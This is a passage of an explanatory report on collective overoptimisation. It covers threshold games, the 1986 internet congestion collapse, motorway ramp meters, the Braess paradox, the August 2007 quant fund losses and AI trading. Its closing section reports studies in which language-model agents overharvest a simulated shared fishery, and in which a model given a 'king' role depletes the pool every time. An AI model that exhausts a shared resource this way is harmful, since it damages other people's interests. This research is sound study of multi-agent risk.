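The chip game meets the two conditions about size. If all ten players buy 20 chips, no single player can bring the total below 150 by buying none, but together they can. The game fails the condition about metrics because each player's metric, the money they take home, includes the loss. The players also know the rules, the possible thresholds and the number of other players, so if they cross the threshold, they do so knowing the risk.

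The experiments are therefore a better guide to the cod fishery after 1989, when the fisheries minister knew the stock was in trouble, than to the fishery before then. They suggest that a somewhat better estimate of the stock would not have changed his decision to put off the full cut.

These experiments provide less evidence about agents with a common goal. In the chip game with a threshold between 100 and 200, an expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group, through the payments and the lower risk. Players who cared only about the group's total would therefore buy all 200 chips, even without knowing the threshold. Uncertainty leads to failure because each player has a private incentive to save money.

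Agents in Manheim's Model 1.2 have no such incentive, but they cannot see the total. This makes them more like the agents in the earlier example, who each choose as if they were alone. An experiment to test this problem would have to pay everyone according to the group's result and hide the number of players.

These results also come mainly from students playing for small sums, often in only ten groups per version. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026) covers 165 sources, including studies of threshold games, and credits such games with simplifying the trade-off between private and common interests, which helps clarify how people cooperate. It is a scoping review, which maps a field without combining its results into one estimate, so it does not show how large the effect of an unknown threshold would be outside the laboratory.

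## Congestion on the internet in 1986 and on motorways

Unlike the players in the chip game, computers that share a network link can correct their mistakes. They don't know the link's limit or how many others are using it, but they get feedback within seconds and can adjust repeatedly. In 1986, the way they adjusted made overload worse, until a few software changes corrected it. Drivers on a crowded motorway also get quick feedback, but they have less reason to act on it.

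### The collapse of October 1986

The internet had about 10,000 users in 1986, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. That October it had the first of a series of "congestion collapses", which Jacobson (1988) set out to explain in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. The data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, where he worked, and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. This was an 800-fold drop, though Jacobson calls it a factor of a thousand. A page of 2,000 characters that used to take half a second to send would have taken almost seven minutes.

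The computers followed a common set of rules, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The sender cuts its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. If a timer expires before the sender gets an acknowledgement, it treats the packet as lost and sends another copy. The sender can have several unacknowledged packets in transit at once, up to a limit called its window.

Resending lost packets is what makes delivery reliable, and nobody was cheating. The revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) puts much of the blame on the programs that implemented the protocols rather than the protocols themselves. The obvious way to write such a program could produce exactly the wrong response to congestion.

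### How resending fills a link

The term "congestion collapse" comes from Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*. John Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, which ran a heavily loaded network of its own, and he described the mechanism two years before the failure at Berkeley:

1. A burst of new traffic, such as a large file transfer, lengthens the queues at the gateways, the machines that pass packets from one network to another.
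2. Delays grow faster than the senders can update their estimates, so timers expire while packets are still waiting in a queue.
3. The senders transmit copies of packets that were going to arrive anyway. The copies lengthen the queues, and more timers expire.
4. The queues fill up and the gateways discard packets, which the senders then have to transmit again as well.

If every packet crosses the slowest link three times, a link that carries 30 packets a second delivers only ten new ones, although everybody is sending more than before. The network does not recover by itself. When Nagle's team deliberately pushed their own network into the collapsed state, it stayed there. Giving the gateways more memory would only have delayed the collapse and made it worse, since longer queues cause longer delays and more duplicates.

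The timers were especially prone to this error. The TCP standard suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time. Jacobson calculated that this was enough only when the network ran at 30 per cent of its capacity or less. In a later collapse, the Arpanet, one of the internet's main networks, was running at 75 per cent, a load at which round-trip times should be expected to vary by a factor of sixteen.

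He described the growth of the queues with a simple equation:

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

Lᵢ is the average queue during the i-th short interval, N is the part that comes from new traffic, and γ is the fraction of the previous queue that carries over, including the copies it causes. If N is 10, the queue settles at 20 when γ is 0.5 and at 100 when γ is 0.9. A small increase in load can push γ above 1, and the queue then grows exponentially instead of settling.

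To reproduce the problem, Jacobson had four machines at his laboratory each send a megabyte to a partner at the university over the same link. The queue for the link held 50 packets, and each sender could have up to 32 packets awaiting acknowledgement, so any two senders could overflow the queue but one could not. The machines sent 11,000 packets, of which 4,000 were repeats. The link could carry 25 kilobytes a second, or about 6 for each connection. But one connection got 8, two got 5 each, one got 0.5, and the remaining 6 or so was wasted.

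The senders were trying to put about 25 per cent more into the link than it could carry, and they wasted capacity by retransmitting packets that were merely late. Jacobson points out that if they had retransmitted only the packets the gateway had discarded, they would still have filled the link with useful data, which would have been "anti-social but not self-destructive".

This makes the collapse the clearest example of group overoptimisation so far. In the test, one window of 32 packets was too small to overflow the queue, but two were enough. The metric also failed in the way the definition requires, because an expired timer had usually meant a lost packet but increasingly meant a delayed one past the threshold. A sender with full information would have waited, since sending a second copy of a packet already in the queue doesn't help it.

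The condition about size does not hold everywhere. Nagle had seen a few badly behaved machines block a gateway by themselves. In another of Jacobson's tests, a single connection that started by sending a whole window at once used only 35 per cent of its available bandwidth and sent some data five times.

### Adding one and halving

Jacobson and Michael Karels made seven changes to the TCP software in Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system. They wanted each connection, once it was running steadily, to put a new packet into the network only when an old one had left. One change made the timer for resending packets account for how much delays varied, which almost eliminated needless resending. Another, called slow start, made a connection begin with one packet and double its window every round trip, instead of sending a full window immediately.

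These changes stopped senders from misreading delays but did not determine how much each should send when several shared a link. For this, Jacobson borrowed a rule from Raj Jain's group at Digital Equipment Corporation. A sender enlarges its window by one packet per round trip as long as acknowledgements arrive, and halves the window when a packet is lost. This rule is called additive increase and multiplicative decrease, and it took three lines of code.

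Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explain why it leads senders towards equal shares. Suppose a link can carry 11 packets per round trip, and two senders have reached 9 and 3:

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loss | 9 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| After halving | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Second loss, three round trips later | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 12 |
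| After halving | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Third loss, three round trips later | 6.75 | 5.25 | 1.5 | 12 |

Halving both windows halves the gap between them, while adding one packet to each leaves the gap unchanged. So the gap shrinks from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and on towards zero, although the total keeps moving between 6 and 12. If the senders instead cut their windows by the same number of packets, the gap would stay at 6. If they both increased their windows by the same percentage, A would always have three times as much as B.

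Jacobson gave further reasons for the asymmetry. Queues in a congested network grow exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast. Increases have to be small because a network is easy to fill and slow to empty. Senders still have to keep trying small increases, because if two senders share a link equally and one leaves, the other will waste half the capacity unless it tests for more.

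### What the rule needs

Senders don't need to know how many others there are, because halving every window halves the total whether there are two senders or 200. In Manheim's Model 1.1, by contrast, the safe level of effort depended on the number of agents. Chiu and Jain assume that each user learns only whether the link is overloaded. They add that their analysis applies to other shared resources, which could include a job queue flooded by AI agents.

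The overshoot still grows with the number of senders. Two senders together add two packets per round trip and can exceed the limit by at most two, while 200 can exceed it by up to 200. The rule also relies on crossing the limit repeatedly, which would not be acceptable in a fishery and is acceptable here only because a small overload does little damage and the senders can reverse it at once.

Packet loss works as a signal only if it indicates overload. It usually did, because damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1 per cent of packets on most routes. The signal should also reach every user. Chiu and Jain's proof assumes that all users receive the same signal and respond before the next one, but real networks do not guarantee this.

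When Jacobson ran his test again with the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the senders used the whole link. But two connections got 8 kilobytes a second and the other two only 4.5. He traced the difference to older software at the receiving end of the slower connections, which delayed acknowledgements. The delays made the senders on those connections transmit in bursts, lose three times as many packets and cut their windows more often.

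The rule also depends on every sender following it. Suppose both senders in the example have reached 6, and B keeps adding packets but stops halving. After four losses, A is down to about 1.4 and B is at 10. Jacobson acknowledged that the sending computers could keep the total within capacity but could not ensure fair shares, because only the gateways have information about all the traffic. He proposed that gateways discard most packets from any sender that took too much.

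He seems to have had little trouble with cheats at first, as he reports none in his paper. Many machines ran the same Berkeley software, so correcting one program could change how all of them behaved once their operators installed the new version. The shared code had spread the mistake in the same way.

### Density and flow on a motorway

A motorway can also deliver less when more people try to use it. In the 1930s, the American engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed that average speed falls in a straight line as density (the number of vehicles per kilometre) rises. Flow, the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, is density times speed:

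flow = vk(1 − k/K)

Here v is the speed on an empty road, k is the density, and K is the density at which traffic stops. If v is 100 km/h and K is 100 vehicles per kilometre, the results are:

| Density (vehicles per km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

The road carries as many vehicles an hour at a density of 20 as at 80, but at 20 they travel four times as fast. The curve of flow against density has the same form as the growth of the cod stock, with its maximum at half of capacity, and it can produce a similar runaway decline. Suppose 2,400 vehicles an hour keep arriving. If density is 55, the road can carry 2,475, so the crowding eases and density returns to 40. If density is 65, the road can carry only 2,275, so vehicles arrive faster than they leave and density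 rises further.

The regime change develops over time, when vehicles keep arriving at a steady rate while the density is above 60. Greenshields' formula itself is smooth, so it contains no regime change at a density of 50. Real traffic is less orderly than the formula implies, partly because groups of vehicles that enter together force others to brake.

### Switching off the ramp meters

Ramp meters are traffic lights on motorway entrances that let vehicles in a few at a time. In 2000, the Twin Cities of Minneapolis–St Paul had about 430 of them on 340 kilometres of motorway. Some drivers doubted that the wait was worthwhile, so the Minnesota legislature ordered a test, described in Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001).

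The consultants studied four motorway corridors for five weeks with the meters on, from 11 September to 15 October. The state then switched off every meter in the region until 8 December. The consultants ignored the first week, to let drivers adjust, and then collected another five weeks of data.

| Measure, at peak times | Change with the meters off |
|---|---|
| Traffic volume on the motorways | −9% |
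| Vehicle miles travelled, in peak conditions | −14% |
| Motorway travel time | +22%, or 2.5 minutes over about nine miles |
| Average wait at a metered entrance | −2.3 minutes |
| Unpredictability of motorway travel time | +91% |
| Crashes, after seasonal adjustment | +26% |

Average speeds on the motorways fell along with volume, by about 7 miles an hour, or 18 in the busiest hour. If volume had fallen simply because fewer people wanted to use the motorways, the remaining traffic should have moved faster. A fall in both is what one would expect on the crowded side of Greenshields' curve. Traffic on the parallel main roads in the study did not change significantly. The consultants thought that drivers had probably switched to other times or to local streets outside the study.

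Crashes rose from 261 to 476, but autumn darkness and bad weather would have raised them to about 377 anyway. The 26 per cent is the increase above this estimate, so it depends on how well earlier years predict the autumn of 2000. There was no similar city with its meters left on for comparison. Still, side-swipes tripled, which fits with vehicles merging less smoothly.

The consultants estimated that metering saved the whole region only 25,121 hours of travel time a year, because without it drivers saved almost as much time at the entrances as they lost on the motorway. Of its $40 million annual benefit, about $25 million came from more predictable journeys and $18 million from fewer crashes. But Zhang and Levinson (2001), in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, valued the gain in predictability at only about 37 per cent of the gain in average travel time for afternoon traffic on several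 of the motorways. Both studies found that metering made travel times more predictable, but its effect on average times seems less certain.

Zhang and Levinson also found that the meters helped long trips more than short ones. Someone who drives only a few kilometres may wait at the entrance mainly for the benefit of people from the outer suburbs. In Cambridge Systematics' surveys, support for restoring the old system unchanged fell from about 20 to 10 per cent during the shutdown, while support for a modified system rose from about 60 to 70 per cent.

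The state brought the meters back with shorter hours and quicker green lights. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), speeds on the four corridors fell by 5 to 10 per cent between 2000 and 2001. But the share of commuters who wanted all the meters turned off also fell, from 21 to about 14 per cent, which suggests that many drivers preferred a slightly slower motorway to a longer wait at the ramp.

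Motorway drivers fit the definition of group overoptimisation less well than the computers did. They can cause a jam only as a group, but their metric largely keeps working, because each driver wants a short journey and can see how long it is taking. Joining a slow motorway may still be faster than the alternatives, even for a driver who knows it will delay everyone behind. This is closer to the tragedy of the commons, which explains why the remedy was holding drivers at a red light rather than giving them better information.

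### A new road that slows everyone down

Drivers can also make one another worse off on roads where traffic flow never breaks down. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can increase everybody's travel time.

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city through either North or South. The roads from the suburb to North and from South to the city are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 50 drivers on it. The roads from the suburb to South and from North to the city are wide and always take 25 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each spends 10 minutes on a narrow road and 25 on a wide one, or 35 in total.

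The government then builds a link from North to South that takes one minute. Driving to North and crossing the link takes 21 minutes even if everyone does it, so nobody has a reason to take the 25-minute road to South. For the same reason, drivers at North prefer the link and the second narrow road to the wide road into the city. All 1,000 use both narrow roads, and the journey takes 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 minutes. A driver who went back to either of the old routes would take 45 minutes.

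This is a failure of selfish routing, not group overoptimisation. The formula for travel time on each road stays the same throughout, and each additional driver on a narrow road delays the others by the same 1.2 seconds. The link shortens journeys when there are fewer than 800 drivers and lengthens them slightly when there are just over 800, so there is no regime change. Each driver's metric is also accurate, and telling all the drivers about the paradox would not change anyone's fastest route.

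Closing the link would bring the journey back to 35 minutes. A planner who could assign routes would do slightly better by sending 200 drivers over the link and 400 along each of the old routes, for an average of 34.6 minutes. But the 200 would take 25 minutes and the other 800 would take 37, so the planner would have to stop the 800 from switching.

### Do navigation apps help?

An app that gives each driver the fastest route could cause this kind of failure on a large scale, or it could spread traffic more evenly than drivers would on their own. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, tested both possibilities by simulating the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who followed them from none to all in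 steps of 10 per cent. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors.

In light traffic, the services usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and more so as more drivers followed them. In heavy traffic, the benefit often peaked and then shrank as use grew. In Rome, which had the worst results, Bing Maps reduced emissions most when 20 per cent of drivers used it, and Google Maps when 40 per cent did. With wider use, emissions rose above the level without any navigation service, by up to 9.1 per cent for Bing Maps and 2.2 per cent for Google Maps. In Milan, however, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them.

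Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the difference to where the services sent the traffic. The services favoured lightly used main roads in Milan and already busy ones in Rome. Even TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for each driver's fuel consumption, showed the same pattern. On an artificial grid, emissions kept falling with wider use when all vehicles made the same trip, but levelled off when two streams of traffic had to cross.

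In heavy traffic in Rome, this resembles group overoptimisation. Each recommended route looks good by the service's own metric, and the harm begins only when enough drivers follow similar advice. But the simulation used typical traffic for the time of day, not live conditions, so the services could not react to jams their own users had caused. Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that continuous feedback would make the concentration worse. It might equally reduce the concentration if the apps noticed jams early enough and did not send everyone to the same alternative.

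*Routing Around the Queue* (2026) gives some support to the more hopeful view. In its simulation, vehicles exchanged reports of delays and could take a bypass 6 per cent longer than the direct route. This brought no measurable benefit in light traffic, but in heavy traffic, when queues had raised the direct route's time from 161 to 339 seconds, it produced a saving of 3.28 per cent across all vehicles. The network was much simpler than a city's, with one obvious way round the queue.

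Routes chosen for the benefit of all drivers could achieve more. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a centralised strategy that reduced the time lost in congestion by up to 30 per cent, or one to three minutes per journey. Cornacchia and colleagues doubt that today's services can achieve this, because the services cannot make drivers accept a slower route.

Google Research has tried a milder version on real roads. Over six months in ten large American cities, it changed Google Maps to steer trips away from selected congested stretches when an alternative took about the same time. Google applied the change to a whole city at once and alternated it with the normal version from day to day, because drivers who follow new advice also affect everyone else on the road. Google says the experiment shows that such changes improve traffic overall, but it compared two versions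 of the app, so it cannot show how traffic would flow if nobody used the app.

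## The losses of quantitative funds in August 2007

Investment funds that follow similar models can crowd a trade, much as a navigation app can crowd a road by sending many drivers the same way. In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States lost between 5 and 30 per cent of their value within about two weeks. The worst losses began over two days when the stock market as a whole was rising.

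### How the funds made money

A market-neutral equity fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. To sell short, the fund borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them, so it gains if their price falls. When the whole market drops, the gain on the second group roughly cancels the loss on the first. The fund earns only the difference between the two groups' returns.

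That difference is usually small, so funds enlarge it with leverage, which means holding positions worth more than their own capital. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) gives the example of a fund with $100 million of shares bought and $100 million sold short. If these positions gain or lose $2 million, a fund with $100 million of capital gains or loses 2 per cent, and a fund with $25 million gains or loses 8 per cent. The second fund's leverage is 8:1, because its positions add up to $200 million, eight times its capital.

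The rival funds kept their methods secret but chose similar shares because they searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform expensive ones. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk and build portfolios. Each fund's trade was sensible on its own, but together the funds put too much money into pursuing the same small profit, which is known as a crowded trade.

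To study the effects, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners. For example, if the average share rose by 1 per cent, the strategy buys a share that fell by 1 per cent and sells short the same amount of one that rose by 3 per cent. It profits when prices reverse, as they often do after someone buys or sells in a hurry.

Before trading costs, the strategy's average daily return at a leverage of 2:1 fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.57 per cent in 1998 and 0.13 per cent in 2007. By then, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998. Khandani and Lo had no direct records of funds' leverage, but they think many funds increased it in response to shrinking returns.

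### Five days in August

The simulated strategy had the following returns in the week of 6 August. Khandani and Lo calculated them at 2:1 leverage and multiplied them by four to show what a fund at 8:1 might have experienced.

| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
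| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum | −0.43% | −1.72% |

On Tuesday and Wednesday, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose. It fell by 2.95 per cent on Thursday, when the trouble seems to have spread to funds that mostly just own shares. On Friday, the strategy recovered most of its losses.

A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost very little. But after losing more than a quarter of their capital in three days, many managers had cut their positions, by choice or because their lenders required it. By the same simple addition, a fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have finished the week down 13.6 per cent.

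Real funds also lost money. Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper with the same main title, cite press reports from the time that Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18 per cent for the month by 8 August and that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week.

### Evidence for forced selling

Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large funds sold their positions quickly, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. These funds then sold to reduce their own risk, which caused further losses.

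Friday's rebound is the strongest evidence for this. Prices tend to recover when a seller just needed cash, but if bad news about the companies had caused the fall, prices should have stayed down. The losses were also heaviest in the shares of medium-sized companies and some smaller ones. Large quantitative funds prefer these shares because the biggest companies offer too little profit and the smallest are too hard to trade in bulk.

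The second paper uses records of individual trades and dates the start of the selling earlier. It simulates five portfolios based on well-known measures, such as a company's accounting value relative to its share price. The portfolios based on value had been losing money since July, and trading had become unusually heavy in the shares ranked highest or lowest on such measures. By 26 July, a trade of a given size moved prices about 50% more than on 2 July. Khandani and Lo identify a burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

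They also suspect that some buyers withdrew on 8 August. Fast-trading hedge funds had been acting as market-makers, who stand ready to buy when others want to sell and to sell when others want to buy. Unlike official market-makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading and could stop at any time. A simulated market-making strategy lost money on 6 and 7 August, and similar losses would have given the funds a reason to withdraw.

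Khandani and Lo stress that all this evidence is indirect. They could not see any fund's positions, loans or trades, and their hedge fund database relied on voluntary reports and left out many of the funds in the headlines. They therefore could not identify the first seller or tell whether it had to sell. A fund with mortgage losses may have needed cash to repay its lenders. Or several managers, worried about the mortgage market, may have reduced their positions as a precaution without realising how many others held them.

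To show that the losses need not mean the funds' models had stopped working, Khandani and Lo imagine funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. The rule has no economic content, but if it were popular and one large fund abandoned it in a hurry, the other funds using it would all lose money. The August losses could therefore have occurred even if the funds had not chosen bad shares, but they suggest that the funds had misjudged the risk of choosing the same shares as each other.

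### Risk estimates from quieter times

Funds and banks commonly measure risk by value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only on a given small share of days, such as one in a hundred. They usually estimate it from past price movements. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the manager has to reduce the portfolio.

In 2006, the simulated strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52 per cent at 2:1 leverage, or 2.08 per cent at 8:1. If returns follow a normal distribution, the strategy at 8:1 should lose about 4.8 per cent of capital or more on one day in a hundred. The losses on 8 and 9 August were each more than twice that. By this calculation, a loss of 11.33 per cent should occur less than once in 100,000 years of trading. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Khandani and Lo reply that such improbable events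 are evidence against the risk estimate.

The estimate came from a period with no forced sale of this kind. The simulated strategy showed no sign of stress even in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse and bond markets were in turmoil. A manager who tested the strategy against that crisis, the worst of the previous decade, would have seen no cause for concern. Fewer funds then combined bonds with this kind of share trading, and they probably used less leverage.

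The funds' own trading may even have made their strategy look less risky. Funds that buy falling shares and sell rising ones keep prices steadier, and Khandani and Lo think this may partly explain why the stock market had become calmer. The standard deviation of the strategy's returns at 2:1 leverage fell from 1.43 per cent in 2001 to 0.46 per cent in 2005. A fund could have tripled its positions over those years without raising its value at risk, although the positions were becoming harder to sell. Matthew Rothman, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, concluded that the risk models had not allowed for quantitative funds becoming an asset class of their own, with their own contagion.

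Danielsson and Shin described this weakness five years earlier in *Endogenous Risk* (2002). They call risk endogenous when a system generates or amplifies it, and exogenous when it comes from outside. A roulette player can learn the odds from past spins because bets do not affect the wheel, but a poker player cannot rely on past hands in this way because the outcome depends on what the other players do. Danielsson and Shin argue that standard risk models treat markets like roulette, even though market outcomes can depend on what participants do, as in poker.

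In their loop, traders lose money when prices fall. The losses push traders past their risk limits or lead lenders to demand repayment, so the traders sell, which lowers prices again for everyone with the same positions. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, a later article by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, adds that falling prices also raise measured risk, so firms cut their holdings further.

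Danielsson and Shin compare this with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently when it opened in June 2000. People adjusted their stance to keep their balance whenever the bridge moved, and because they all did so at once, they pushed it further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then increased sharply when ten more were added.

### One fund, ten funds and twenty

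An invented example shows how the number of funds can produce a similar threshold. It makes these assumptions:

- Each fund owns 100 units of the same basket of shares, worth $1 million each. It paid with $25 million of its own capital and $75 million of borrowed money, and has sold nothing short.
- All the funds put their value at risk at 3 per cent of what their shares are worth, and none may let it exceed 12 per cent of capital. They begin exactly at this limit, with $3 million at risk and $25 million of capital.
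- Each unit that any fund sells lowers the price of every unit by $200. Nobody else buys.
- The funds sell in small steps, and only as much as the limit requires.

An outside seller now pushes the price down by 1 per cent. Each fund's shares fall to $99 million and its capital to $24 million, so its value at risk rises to 12.4 per cent of capital. To get back to 12 per cent, each fund has to sell about three units, leaving it with $96 million of shares.

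If there is only one fund, its sale lowers the price by another 0.06 per cent, and the process soon dies out. Ten funds sell about 30 units between them and lower the price by 0.6 per cent, which causes new losses and forces all ten to sell again. Once the selling stops, the results are:

| Identical funds | Total fall in price | Capital each fund loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 9.3% |
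| 15 | 6.4% | 23% |
| 20 | 22% | 63% |

The market behaves differently once there are 17 funds. For each 1 per cent fall in the price, the 17 funds together sell about 51 units, which lowers the price by slightly more than another 1 per cent. Even a tiny first loss therefore grows by itself and stops growing only because the funds have fewer units left to sell. With 20 funds, each sells about half its holding.

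Every fund has the same shares, limit and risk estimate in all four rows. A manager who tested their fund alone against a 1 per cent shock would expect to lose 4.2 per cent of its capital, no matter how many other funds there were. Danielsson and Shin recommend that such tests include the reactions of other traders. The example leaves out any rise in measured risk per dollar of shares, which would force the funds to sell more.

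### Rivals with the same positions

The August losses clearly meet the condition about metrics. Value at risk was a reasonable guide to the danger when few funds held these positions, but not once many did. Shrinking returns were a visible warning, but leverage hid them from anyone who looked only at a fund's profit on its capital.

The funds' combined sales also probably pushed the market past a threshold, given how quickly prices fell and recovered. It is less certain whether a single fund could have done this, though if one very large fund started the losses on 7 August, it may have come close. But its sales hurt so many other funds only because they held the same shares, and Thursday's losses are best explained by many funds cutting their positions at once. This was therefore probably a case of group overoptimisation, but confirming it would require the trading records that Khandani and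 Lo lacked.

The funds were rivals with no common goal, each seeking profits for its own investors. Their goals were aligned only in that their profits rose and fell together, because they held the same positions. The earlier formula for pushes that add up depends on the correlation between the agents' actions, which can be as high among rivals as among partners. Manheim's warning about aligned goals therefore also applies to competitors who have arrived at the same method.

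Full information would have removed some of the danger, though perhaps not all. Khandani and Lo expected later sell-offs of this kind to do less damage, because managers now had a better idea of how many others held similar shares. But a manager who knows that a trade is crowded may try to sell before the rest, so the danger can come from the funds' conflicting interests as well as from their ignorance.

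### Variety, capital and disclosure

Danielsson and Shin think ordinary risk models work well enough when traders hold a variety of positions. In the example, 20 funds split evenly between two unrelated baskets would behave like two groups of ten, and a shock to one basket would cost its owners 9.3 per cent of their capital instead of 63 per cent.

But funds with different models can still hold the same positions, because managers who study the same data tend to find the same patterns. Even traditional stock-pickers had adopted some of the measures that quantitative funds used. In Khandani and Lo's thought experiment, even a fund that chose shares by an entirely different rule would lose money on any it owned in common with the seller.

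A larger capital buffer would give funds time to wait for a rebound. If each fund in the example had a third more capital and bought no extra shares, the price could fall by 11 per cent before anyone had to sell. But the funds would have to leave the buffer unused in good times. If they spent it on more shares until they reached the limit again, 13 funds, rather than 17, would be enough to start the runaway selling.

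Competition discourages funds from reducing leverage. Khandani and Lo point out that if all funds agreed to reduce it, each could earn more by quietly breaking the agreement while the others kept it. They doubt that such agreements would last without enforcement. Lenders also have a reason to allow high leverage, since a strict lender can lose business to a lenient one.

Regulators can relax a limit when it is about to force everyone to sell. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25 per cent fall in the market. Danielsson and Shin cite this as a sensible response to endogenous risk. Relaxing limits would have been harder in August 2007, because many of them came from private lenders, who had their own money to protect.

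Managers generally did not know how crowded their trades were, and disclosing funds' positions would address this most directly. But a fund's positions are trade secrets, and Khandani and Lo doubted that anyone could map the connections between funds and lenders without new powers for regulators. Publishing an anonymous total for each type of trade might reveal less about individual funds, but the totals would have to be recent, because the August sell-off was over within days.

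Sellers can also announce a large sale in advance, a practice called sunshine trading. This tells others that the seller has no secret bad news, so they can buy with more confidence. But a fund whose lender wants repayment the same afternoon has little time to announce a sale, and doing so might prompt its rivals to sell first.

### Do AI traders behave alike?

The spread of language models has renewed the worry about crowded trades. *Algorithmic monoculture*, discussed earlier in connection with hiring, could also crowd trades if many investors relied on a few models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) cites reports by the Financial Stability Board, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. These reports raise the possibility that machines will make financial institutions act alike, and they also note that few companies supply the technology. *Trading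 Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the financial services committee of the US House of Representatives sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including questions about correlated decisions and herding, in which traders follow one another.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether language models trade more steadily than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put models into a type of laboratory market in which human players usually create a bubble and then a crash. The models generally kept prices close to what the asset was worth, and their bubbles were milder than those of human groups. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found human habits in the AI traders in its simulated market. They expected recent price movements to continue, and tended to sell investments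 that had gained and keep those that had lost.

Neither experiment settles whether AI traders herd more than people. The first used older models and measured bubbles rather than herding, and either can occur without the other. In the second, traders who all expected trends to continue could have bought or sold together without watching one another.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines correlation more directly, although it compares language models with simple trading programs instead of people. In its simulated markets, more capable models were more likely to make the same moves when those moves did not correct the price. Even so, adding language models from every family tested brought prices closer to the true value. This benefit vanished when the models all relied on the same misleading information, and the market could then become less stable than one with only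 random traders. The funds of 2007 may have had a similar double effect, since they steadied share prices for years by trading against the crowd, but then all traded the same way themselves.

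## Language-model agents drawing on a shared reserve

Researchers have also put language models in charge of a simulated common-pool resource, which lets researchers repeat a run as often as they like. Most of these tests are based on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

### GovSim and its successors

In GovSim's fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, they privately choose how much to catch, and they can talk freely. The fish they leave then double, up to the limit of 100, and the fishery collapses if fewer than five units remain. The group can therefore take 50 units a round, or 10 each, from a full lake indefinitely. If all five take 11 each round, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth round's catch empties the lake. If the others caught nothing, a single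 agent would have to take more than 50 units to start such a decline.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models that were current at the time. Even the best model kept the shared resource going for all 12 rounds in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups overused the resource more when their agents could not talk to each other.

Results for newer models vary with the details of the game. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the game where an agent starves if it cannot get seven units a round. Agents could talk, and fish were plentiful. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs, but it lasted with no agent starving in only 52.5 per cent.

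Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reports much better results from a related game with four equal agents. GPT-5, o3 and three older models each preserved the pool in all five runs, though o4-mini did so in only two. The temptation to take more was also weaker, because agents earn money from what they leave in the pool as well as from what they take. Taking one more unit earns an agent 1 but reduces its share of the remainder by 0.75, so it gains only 0.25.

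Borah then gave one agent, the "boss", more power by letting it choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. The boss faced the same limit of $30 a round, and the group could safely take $60, so the boss could not deplete a full pool alone. GPT-5 still preserved the pool in every run, while o3's success rate fell to 40 per cent. When a "king" could take everything the others had left, GPT-5 failed every time. A king can cross the threshold without help, so that failure is not group overoptimisation.

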